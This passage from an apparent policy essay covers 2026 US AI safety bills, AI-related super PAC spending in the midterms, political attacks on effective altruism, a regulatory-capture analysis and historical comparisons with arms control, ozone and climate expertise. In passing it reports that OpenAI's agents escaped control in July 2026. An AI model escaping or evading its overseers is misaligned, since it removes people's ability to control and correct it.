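In the Senate, Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked on a draft with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the text before the public had seen it. Cruz described the draft's purpose as dealing with biological and nuclear threats, which leaves out loss of control.

The draft would impose a "duty of care" on developers. The senators debated letting the commerce secretary ask companies for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). They also wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, and the draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

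Disagreements with Anthropic put an agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a summary of reporting by Punchbowl. The company wanted developers to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions. California had already settled on roughly this combination of more transparency and less enforcement. By late September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said a committee could take up the bill only after the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Hashim and colleagues left the Senate draft out of their 4 December list of serious bills.

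They also left out the most radical proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, for a new federal agency that would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The LessWrong post *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) called it the only bill in Congress substantially more ambitious than the others. The proposal resembles the October 2025 letter that Bengio backed, but that doesn't show who advised Sanders.

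Two other proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement similar to the licensing that Jason Matheny of RAND recommended to a House committee in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two House Democrats and a Republican, would let the government's testing centre limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities. The draft could effectively ban fully automated AI research, although most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

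| Proposal | Who checks the models | Government's main power | Stronger state laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding safety standards | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approve each advanced model before release | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases, limit the pace | Survive |
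| Senate draft, stalled | Companies supply proof on request | Block unsafe models | Overridden |

### Money in the midterms

On 14 October 2026, three weeks before the midterm elections, Axios published a report by Curi headlined "AI safety money floods into political races". Industry investors and executives had started first, setting up a super PAC called Leading the Future in August 2025. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favours light regulation and a federal law that overrides state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its largest donors as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, with $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, with another $25 million. By April 2026 the group and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI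 influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

A rival network, Public First, formed a few months after Leading the Future to support candidates who wanted tighter rules. Its non-profit arm said in June that it had raised $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) put Anthropic's share at $20 million. Anthropic barred any use of its gift for elections, but this restriction probably matters less than it seems, because money for the non-profit's other work leaves more of its remaining donations free for campaigning. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

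The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. More than two-fifths went to a single race in New York City, for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores lost, but nearly everyone else the networks supported won. CNBC counted 25 winners among Leading the Future's 28 candidates, with two still awaiting a vote, while Public First's candidates all won except Bores. These results suggest that both sides mostly backed candidates who were likely to win anyway. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and cited observers who thought the companies had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

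By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million as of 6 November. Groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million. The second figure combines AI safety groups with what Gage calls AI populists, including the Guardrails Alliance, which attacked industry-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts (Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

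All 11 candidates whom the populist groups targeted lost. So did most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported, and Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But Public First is partisan, and Democrats won control of Congress, so many of those Republicans would have lost even without any AI money in the election. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined AI with data centres, some of those voters may have been angry about a local data centre without having any opinion on whether models can escape control.

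Company money on the pro-safety side also drew criticism. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the contest mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. In the opinion piece *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire*, Gallagher (2026) warned Democrats against letting companies that want to shape regulation pay for campaigns and safety initiatives.

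### The attack on effective altruism

In September 2026 the Trump administration turned against effective altruism, the movement that had funded and staffed much of the AI safety field. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

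The remarks show only how officials wanted voters to see the issue. The grants and fellowships that Politico traced in 2023 are real, but calling a movement dangerous adds no evidence about what its members did with them and does not answer their arguments about AI. Critics of the campaign replied that it distracted from growing public concern, and some worried that it would undo the common ground then forming between the parties.

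The article also cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and suggests that the attacks had backfired. The poll shows that the fear had spread far beyond one philosophical movement, so discrediting the movement would no longer remove it, but a single poll cannot show that the attacks backfired. The attacks did not make the subject wholly partisan, since a Republican, Celeste Maloy, put her name to the SAFE AI Act less than three months later.

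### Research or politics?

Safety researchers disagree about how much political work they should do themselves. Those who favor doing more argue that researchers already know of many useful precautions that companies don't use, so talking to officials will help more than publishing another paper. Others fear that campaigning will make AI safety a partisan cause or produce a bad law that is hard to repeal.

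The LessWrong post takes the first side, though it recommends persuasion rather than campaign money. Its writer complains that researchers in San Francisco end discussions of competition between companies by saying "we need more regulation", as if they had no control over what a law contains. Congressional staff often write the bills and don't know whom to trust, so a researcher with a short memo and a few free hours could make a difference. The post describes the bills as less prominent and less polarised than most issues. That is hard to accept for AI in general after an election in which most voters named AI and data centres as a major factor, but it may still be true of a clause about who can license an auditor.

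Such clauses can matter a great deal to the researchers. People involved in drafting told the writer of conditions that might keep METR and Apollo Research from becoming licensed evaluators. One would admit only for-profit firms, and another would exclude anyone who took money from funders with ties to AI companies. Because Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, the second condition might rule out every group his foundation supports. This is hearsay from private conversations, but it shows how expertise and self-interest can favor the same policy. METR may well be the best body to investigate an escaped model, and it would also gain from a law that let it do so.

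### A community inside a coalition

Haas observed that expert networks lose influence over an issue as it becomes politically salient. Politicians must then consider voters and donors as well as advisers. The federal bills partly fit this pattern. Much of the pressure behind them came from an election that was as much about jobs and electricity bills as about catastrophe, and from the summer's escapes, which legislators could read about in the news. Kingdon's account explains the timing well, since proposals such as licensing had been available for three years when the political mood changed. It also explains why the override of state laws, a credible alternative as late as September, had dropped out of all three bills that Hashim and colleagues took seriously in December.

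But public attention to AI does not explain everything in the bills. Few voters who disliked data centres were asking Congress to limit automated AI research. That demand came from people who worry about AI systems building their successors, including the employees who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Researchers seem to have lost control over whether Congress takes up the subject but kept some influence over the content of its bills.

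Someone who pays for a candidate's advertisements can still share causal beliefs with other experts, but the spending makes Haas's withdrawal test harder to pass. A researcher who finds that models are safer than she thought can publish the result and change her advice. A super PAC that has raised money on the opposite claim must answer to its donors and has candidates in the middle of a race, so it would be much more likely to attack the study.

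The electoral groups are therefore better described as interest groups, even where their founders share the safety researchers' beliefs. Together with the researchers, sympathetic legislators, Anthropic and the populists, they look like one of Sabatier's advocacy coalitions, with Leading the Future at the centre of the opposing coalition. The label is provisional because Sabatier meant alliances that last a decade or more, and these groups are barely a year old. The populists may also split from the researchers once a bill forces them to choose between limits on data centres and tests for loss of control.

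The researchers can remain an epistemic community inside this coalition if they keep judging evidence by their own standards and publish results even when they embarrass their allies. That will be harder for researchers whose funders also pay for campaigns, and legislators will have more reason to ask who paid for the evidence.

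## Was it capture or ordinary expert advice?

Critics of the AI safety community's influence on governments often call it capture, but they mean different things by the word. Some say AI companies use talk of safety to shape the rules for themselves. Others say that a network of philanthropists has captured the experts officials rely on, or that officials absorbed one worldview from people they admired and often met.

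The evidence of capture is strongest against the companies, though it mostly concerns weakening rules rather than exaggerating danger. The philanthropists had a conflict of interest, but nobody has shown that policy moved towards their financial interests. Officials may well have absorbed a worldview from the people they dealt with, but this would not be capture in the usual sense unless somebody set out to make that happen.

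### What an accuser has to show

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Harvard regulation scholars Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that people blame capture for almost every regulatory failure without looking closely at the evidence. They give the example of a father who is murdered days after neighbours hear him arguing bitterly with his son. The police should investigate the son, but no court should convict him because of the argument.

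Their historical example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' views. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

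An accuser who accepts Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, has to supply three things:

1. a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that opponents can challenge and perhaps refute
2. a consistent or repeated shift in policy away from that interest and towards the regulated industry's
3. intent and action by the industry to bring the shift about

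Defining the public interest is the hardest part of testing for capture. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* attributes scholars' failure to find an objective test to the value judgment in the usual definitions of capture. In ProMarket, an online publication about economics and regulation, Carpenter suggests deriving the public interest from statutes that Congress passed, the president signed and the courts upheld if challenged. That works for an agency that drifts from its mandate, but much of the alleged capture of AI policy happened before there was a statute.

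Experts don't agree on the goals of AI regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 American and European experts on AI policy, who between them named 14 goals. Only the prevention of harm came up in most interviews (15 of the 17). Among critics, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, want governments to worry less about artificial general intelligence. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, want social well-being, redistributive justice and democratic control of AI, and argue that even the EU's AI Act puts growth and innovation first. By that standard, capitalism has captured AI policy, but someone who thinks growth serves the public has no reason to agree.

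Carpenter also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong, so someone alleging capture does not have to show that an industry dictated a whole policy.

### Do companies use safety to shape the rules?

The charge against the companies has four premises. The companies gain from some rules and lose from others. They present the rules they prefer as safety measures. Officials cannot check this claim for themselves, so they adopt those rules. The public ends up worse off than it would under some credible alternative.

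In the best-known version of the capture argument, companies want strict rules that will keep out competitors. Engstrom (2013) summarises the classic theory, in which firms with a lot at stake organise to get the rule they want, while the many people who would each lose a little do not. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that there are strong reasons to expect capture in AI safety regulation too. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares safety advocates to the Baptists in an old story about American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the bans would help them sell more illegal liquor. On this view, sincere researchers give companies a respectable case for rules that the companies want for profit.

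These are reasons to expect capture, but they don't show that it happened. Only three of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of them thought that regulatory barriers to entry didn't matter when a training run could cost a billion dollars. Most of the interviewees feared weak rules or none at all. The laws passed in California and New York also fit the theory poorly, because they put their main duties only on large developers, while a law designed to keep out competitors should burden start-ups.

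In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make the opposite accusation, that companies use safety work to keep regulation light. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that people could design software to reduce the law's burden on them, as the designers of file-sharing networks did by making copyright hard to enforce. Wu treated lobbying as the main way to change a law, and Yew and Judge think technical safety work can also serve that purpose.

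Yew and Judge's best example is model testing. Companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous, which supports relying on voluntary safety frameworks. They also call the science of testing "nascent", which supports waiting before passing laws. OpenAI used the word in 2023 when it urged governments to help improve the tests. Dario Amodei used it in Anthropic's response to SB 1047, where he gave the early state of the science as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Company grants and government institutes then make the tests more respectable, which strengthens the case for the voluntary system. Yew and Judge compare the strategy to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a larger fire cannot cross it.

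Yew and Judge both hold posts at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre, so this criticism comes from inside the field. They do not argue that the tests are necessarily ineffective. The companies' two statements are compatible, because a test can be good enough to justify caution and still too crude to write into a statute. Yew and Judge explain how a company could benefit from the word "nascent", but they don't show that the word changed a law.

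Birhane and colleagues tried to count such behaviour. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles from around the time of the final negotiations over the AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They used 25 articles to check the list and 75 from Reuters to see how common each mechanism was. They found 249 instances. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape and that the national interest is at stake.

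Those are arguments for regulating less, so the study gives little support to the idea that companies exaggerate the danger. The count also depends on what Reuters chose to report. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs, but they want policymakers to treat it as an emergency.

The interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted in January and February 2024 give a better idea of how industry influence works. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models at the time. Companies' power to set the agenda came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academia in 10 and control of information in 9. Some experts feared that companies' voluntary safety policies were setting the agenda for regulation, more than a year before California based a law on them. But most did not think that industry had captured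 American AI policy. The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through people they knew.

Public comments to American federal agencies don't suggest that companies were winning by flooding officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 dockets, the files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. After adjustment for comment length, businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many as businesses did, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

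These results count against capture through public comments, but companies can also reach officials in private meetings. Tran and colleagues don't know whether the citations affected any rule. Using Pielke's terms, they call businesses "issue advocates" and civil society groups "honest brokers", because the civil society groups cited more of every kind of source. The number of citations is a weak basis for either label, since an advocate can cite 50 studies that all support the same position.

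The EU's Code of Practice comes closest of all the cases to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because a statute already existed. The AI Act mentions discrimination among the risks of the most capable models, but the drafters of the Code made assessing that risk optional while companies were lobbying for lighter rules. The lobbying is evidence of action and intent, and the change was arguably a shift away from the law's purpose. It would still be weak capture, since the final Code restored some consideration of fundamental rights.

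SB 53 is harder to judge. Legislators weakened it to satisfy opponents, but no earlier California statute had defined what the public interest required. People who think audits protect the public can reasonably call the weakening capture, while others can call it a compromise.

### Did philanthropists capture the experts?

The second charge is that donors with an interest in AI paid for the people who advise the government, and that those people changed policy in a way that served the donors at the public's expense.

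Politico documented the payments in 2023. Naked Capitalism's commentary on that investigation, *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), stressed that most of the main figures "wear many hats" and have links to several influence groups. An official can't easily tell whose interests such an adviser represents.

It is much harder to show that policy served the donors. According to the commentary's headline, the network sought AI policies that favour Silicon Valley. But its members' best-documented proposals were for licensing, and the best-documented result was Biden's order, which required companies to report to the government. Both requirements impose costs on companies such as Anthropic, in which Dustin Moskovitz had invested. If he had wanted to protect that investment, he could have paid for arguments against regulation, as other technology investors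 did.

Carpenter and Moss's definition also concerns a regulated industry, and a foundation is not one. Extending the definition to any group that wants its beliefs adopted would make intent and action easy to prove, because the foundation openly paid people to work on policy. But environmental charities, churches and trade unions would then also count as capturing the government whenever they persuaded it.

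To single out the AI case, critics have to show that the public was worse off. Their strongest point is that officials who worried about catastrophe may have done less about bias and surveillance. The evidence for this is stronger in Britain than in the United States, where Biden's order dealt with both kinds of danger.

The study by Wei and colleagues illustrates how hard it is to find a neutral investigator. Its lead author was a fellow at RAND, one of the foundation's grantees, and gifts to RAND paid for the work. Wei and colleagues disclose this and write frankly about the industry's influence, but their interviews, the most careful on capture in AI policy, covered only influence by companies and left out philanthropists.

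### Did officials absorb one worldview?

The charge of cultural capture is that officials who knew little about AI mostly met people with one view of it, adopted that view because those people were impressive or familiar, and then neglected other dangers. This kind of capture can happen without payments.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2022) made an early version of the charge in a WIRED article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. She wrote that effective altruism had gained "alarming levels of influence" and was driving a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Her complaint was more about AI research than government. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a LessWrong post, applied the idea to regulators, who mix with employees of the companies they oversee because AI experts gather in a few places. This matters more when a law sets flexible standards,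 which give regulators more discretion than fixed rules do. The EU Code's requirement that risks be "acceptable" is one such standard.

Status came up in seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews, but some of the examples contradict the charge. Executives who opposed regulation called outside experts outdated and told officials that the people who really build AI are not afraid of it. One expert thought politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". People with status can therefore spread complacency as well as alarm. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way financial regulators had identified with banks.

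Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that since 2022 many policymakers have adopted the opposite worldview, believing that a country makes itself secure by dismantling safety rules and winning the AI race.

Another difficulty is that Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent. People who talk about AI with an official at dinner may not be trying to steer regulation, and the definition excludes them if they aren't. The official could still make bad policy by believing them too readily.

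If contact and status explain what officials believe, their beliefs should change when their contacts do. The Trump administration is a useful test because its leaders openly disliked the safety movement. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American testing institute in June 2025, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Less than a year later, the administration planned to have the same institute review new models, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described its mood as something like "a mild panic". The National Security Agency was using a new model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Officials could see for themselves what the model could do, so their fear of hacking did not depend on admiring safety researchers.

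The Trump administration was less interested in loss of control, and Trump's June 2026 order left it out. This is what one would expect if the researchers' influence had depended on friends in the White House, because those friends had left by then. In Britain, concern about loss of control survived the change from a Conservative prime minister to a Labour one, but some of the same advisers, such as Jade Leung, were still in place, so personal contact could explain that too. After July 2026, however, officials in every country had a reason to worry regardless of whom they knew, because OpenAI's agents had escaped.

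### The defence and its limits

Defenders of the safety researchers point out that governments had to learn from somebody. Britain's technology department employed only one specialist in frontier AI when Ian Hogarth arrived. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry involvement is inevitable and even desirable, because companies know things that regulators don't.

*Regulatory Capture and Quality* supports this with a formal model. In the model, an industry can spend money on pure influence, which only pulls the regulator towards its side, or on producing information, which also makes a policy's effects less uncertain. The industry may produce the information only for the chance to gain influence, so a regulator whom nobody could sway might learn less.

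But the shortage of expertise was partly a choice. Congress never gave the American institute a budget of its own, which gave the institute more reason to accept staff paid by someone else. Wei and colleagues recommend that governments build up their own expertise and that researchers have independent funding.

Much of the researchers' advice was also public, and governments often rejected it. No government imposed the six-month pause, Congress did not create AI licences, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Officials turn down a lot of advice in other fields too. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 American federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came without any change to the binding text.

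Some of the most important advice was private, including RAND's drafts for the White House and Jeff Alstott's licensing proposal. Private advice is not improper in itself, but critics cannot respond to a proposal they haven't read.

Another argument against the charge of capture is that the largest companies fought many of the rules. They probably did not invent a danger to obtain laws that they then paid people to defeat. Even the AI Now Institute, which thinks that industry expertise led the American government's approach, acknowledges that large parts of the industry fought hard against SB 1047. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* counted thirty lobbyists for Meta, which also opposed regulation. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023.

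This counters the claim that the industry as a whole wanted strict rules. But companies differ, and one company can want different things from different bills. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, then endorsed SB 53, which mostly required what Anthropic was already doing.

Defenders add that experts in every field depend on funding from someone, including the experts who criticise AI safety. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled talking at a leading conference on fairness in AI with people who were very critical of corporate influence, and asking how many of them had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share said yes. Funding alone therefore does not prove that advice is corrupt, although a past affiliation with a company is a much weaker tie than owning a large number of its shares.

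### Jobs, shares and grants

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, wrote that the company now employed a number of new billionaires and multimillionaires who were effective altruists or at least curious about the movement. Shultz is openly hostile to effective altruism, and it is hard to say who counts as curious, but these employees do have a financial interest in the company.

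On the same day, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement had become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to leave the future to AI. Williams wanted "humanists" to take the lead. Forlini described the Trump administration as attacking the movement for promoting AI "doom". Williams's complaint is almost the reverse, because he thinks the movement's ties to the industry make it too weak an opponent.

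Employment, shares and grants can all bias advice, but in different directions. A researcher who works for an AI company, or hopes to, has a reason not to propose anything that would shut it down. An employee with shares may lose money if a law delays the next model, and a charity that expects donations from such employees has a similar interest. A researcher who lives on grants for studying catastrophic risk may be biased the other way, because finding that the risk is small could end the grants. Some people have several of these ties at once, so a critic who finds a conflict of interest still has to show which way the advice leaned.

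People also act against their interests. Dan Hendrycks gave up his stake in a testing company during the fight over SB 1047. Many of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" presumably own shares in the companies they may want to slow down, although they lose little by signing until a slowdown happens. Carpenter and Moss treat a conflict of interest as a reason to investigate, not as proof of capture, and in most of these cases nobody has yet investigated.

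### How to tell them apart

An investigator could look for several things, and the record already contains some evidence on each.

| What to look for | Suggests capture | Suggests advice | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why a draft changed | An interested party asked, without new evidence | Someone produced new evidence | The EU's drafters made discrimination optional after feedback that included company workshops. California's working group took loss of control more seriously after new studies. |
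| What advisers do when their beliefs and interests conflict | They follow their interests | They follow their beliefs | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but later asked for a lower compute threshold. |
| What happens when the advisers leave | The policy lapses | Officials keep it for their own reasons | Washington kept testing models but lost interest in loss of control. |
| Whom officials heard before deciding | One group | Its rivals too | The Bletchley guest list included some critics but no unions. |

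Changes to a draft are the best evidence, because an investigator can date them and compare them with meetings and publications. A policy's fate after the advisers leave is weaker evidence, since a new president may drop a sound policy for political reasons, and a policy's survival is easy to misread. Carpenter and Moss criticise an economist who inferred capture because large firms had stopped asking for changes to a safety rule on cotton dust. The rule could also have lasted because of inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any American law. Similarly, Britain's institute may have lasted because it was useful or cheap, or because nobody powerful objected to it.

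A clearer test may come if Congress passes one of the bills that rely on independent evaluators. Suppose the government licenses a group such as METR, and Anthropic's newly rich employees donate to it or its funders. The group will eventually have to decide whether an Anthropic model is too dangerous to release. Investigators could then compare that decision with its decisions on similar models from OpenAI and Google.

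## Climate, public health and arms control experts compared

In arms control and climate policy, the cost of a rule and how soon people could see the harm seem to have mattered more than consensus among experts. American strategists disagreed seriously about nuclear weapons but helped make possible a binding treaty with the Soviet Union. Climate scientists were nearly unanimous and persuaded almost every government to accept their findings, but could not get governments to agree on who should pay for acting on them. AI safety researchers have mostly won rules that cost little to follow, and the harm they fear most has not happened.

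### Arms control: from a seminar idea to a treaty

In the late 1950s, a group of American strategists and scientists, many of them at RAND, Harvard and MIT, wanted to make it less likely that either superpower would fire nuclear weapons first, however many each had. They called this arms control. Other people who wanted to limit nuclear weapons usually wanted fewer of them. The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced the history of the idea of arms control in Haas's 1992 special issue.

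The idea led to the surprising conclusion that two countries with nuclear missiles would be safer if neither defended itself against them. Suppose each has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack by one would destroy 900 of the other's. The victim could still fire 100 in return, enough to ruin the attacker's cities, so neither country would gain by attacking. Now suppose one of them builds a defence that can stop 100 missiles. The defence would be of little use against a full attack, but it would stop all 100 missiles fired in retaliation. Its owner could attack and escape punishment, so the rival would have a reason to build more missiles or to strike before the defence was ready.

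Members of the group brought this causal belief into government when John F. Kennedy became president in 1961. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, served as Kennedy's science adviser, and Congress created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency the same year. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, came to accept the argument against missile defence. American scientists also made this argument to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings that began in 1957.

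The Soviet leaders were slow to agree. When McNamara made the argument to Premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit in New Jersey in June 1967, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. But formal talks began in 1969, and in May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. In Adler's account, a group of American experts worked out the idea, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiation, and the Soviet government learned it from the Americans.

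The arms control experts were divided into factions. Some hoped arms control would lead to disarmament, while others wanted it to make a large arsenal safer to keep. Donald Brennan, who edited one of the group's founding books, later argued for missile defence. The factions could work together because they all preferred managing the rivalry to trying to win it, and because they had common opponents.

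Other explanations account for much of the timing. By 1969 residents of Boston, Seattle and other cities were protesting against plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, and the American programme survived in the Senate by a single vote. President Nixon therefore had good reason to trade it away. Soviet leaders had reason to fear that American defences would outperform theirs. But a government that only wanted to save money or calm voters could have cancelled its own system without a treaty. The strategists' idea is still the best explanation of why the two countries agreed to limit defences.

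The arms control experts' success was less lasting than Haas's account of institutionalisation would suggest. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* follows the network into the 1990s, when its members supported joint American and Russian programmes to control nuclear materials and employ weapons scientists. Many of these programmes eventually faltered. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

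### Ozone: science and a market for substitutes

Haas himself used the ozone case, which is the one most favourable to experts. Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end it altogether.

Scientific opinion shifted back and forth before the Montreal Protocol. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the US National Academy of Sciences first predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, then cut its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent in the early 1980s. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, stopped paying for research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. None of the models had predicted it, but it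 made the modellers' warning more urgent. When treaty negotiations began, nobody knew whether industrial chlorine or some natural process had caused the hole, and the final proof came just after governments signed.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, the chemical physicist Joe Steed and the atmospheric scientist Mack McFarland, began modeling the effects of rising CFC production, using models like those in an international assessment of the previous year. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario and concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level. Senior managers agreed. In March 1988 an international panel, with McFarland as its only member from industry, reported that ozone was already disappearing over the northern hemisphere. He and Steed recommended that DuPont almost entirely stop producing CFCs, and within a week the company announced that it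 would.

Haas cites DuPont's scientists as evidence that experts can stand by their findings even when these conflict with their employer's immediate economic needs. But Maxwell and Briscoe show that the findings suited the company's longer-term needs quite well. The two most common CFCs had earned little since the 1970s. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few firms could make them. Customers would not pay that price while they could still buy CFCs, so only governments could create the market. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, likewise describes chemical firms that first opposed a binding treaty, then supported it and competed to sell the replacements.

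Profit explains why DuPont could accept a treaty better than it explains how quickly the company moved. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to American senators that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to a Greenpeace case study, *Du Pont*. He reversed himself before the end of the month. Maxwell and Briscoe think that the company had effectively chosen to leave the business in 1986, and that the 1988 report only sped up its exit. The faster exit still mattered, because DuPont had wanted 20 to 30 years for the change. The scientists gave accurate advice that their managers could afford to take. This case doesn't show what would have happened to Steed and McFarland if DuPont had had no substitutes to sell.

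Political pressure also helped. Several American senators had proposed domestic restrictions on CFCs, and *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* records that the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, told one of them that his bills had strengthened the talks. DuPont preferred a weak treaty to a strict national law. But the company did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed its windfall profits and limited some of the substitutes, and electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards without CFC-like chemicals.

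### Climate: agreement on the findings

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess research on global warming. Volunteer scientists write its reports. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists can refuse wording that the full report does not support. The procedure is slow, and it gives oil-exporting countries many chances to soften a sentence, but a government that has approved the text cannot easily dispute the science later. In 2021 governments approved a summary that called human influence on the warming "unequivocal".

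No group of AI experts has a comparable process for government approval. Governments did not have to approve the *International AI Safety Report*, so they were free to ignore it.

When governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, they agree on a description of the problem, not on a policy. In 1992 the US Senate gave unanimous consent to the UN climate convention, which set no binding cuts. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding cuts for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it, largely because it exempted China and India. The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target, and President Obama could join without the Senate's consent partly because he held that it imposed no binding legal obligations on the United States.

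Maxwell and Briscoe predicted this difficulty in 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol. A few producers stood to gain from the ozone treaty, and its costs were spread over millions of buyers, for whom CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Climate policy would instead impose heavy costs on coal, oil and gas companies and the regions that depend on them, while its benefits would be spread across the whole world and over many decades.

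On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international bodies. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the IPCC, its counterpart for biodiversity, the climate convention and the UN Register of Conventional Arms, where countries report their weapons sales.

The IPCC has kept working. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* explains that a country leaves the panel simply by ceasing to take part, which the United States had already begun to do. In March 2025 it missed a plenary for the first time since 1988, and NASA ended its contract to support one of the three working groups. The loss of US funding is serious, since the country has provided about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history. But 55 of the next reports' authors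 work at American institutions, and universities and philanthropists have raised money for their travel. The Trump administration has mostly given up its influence, because the remaining governments will approve the reports' wording without it.

### COVID-19: when ministers asked for a second opinion

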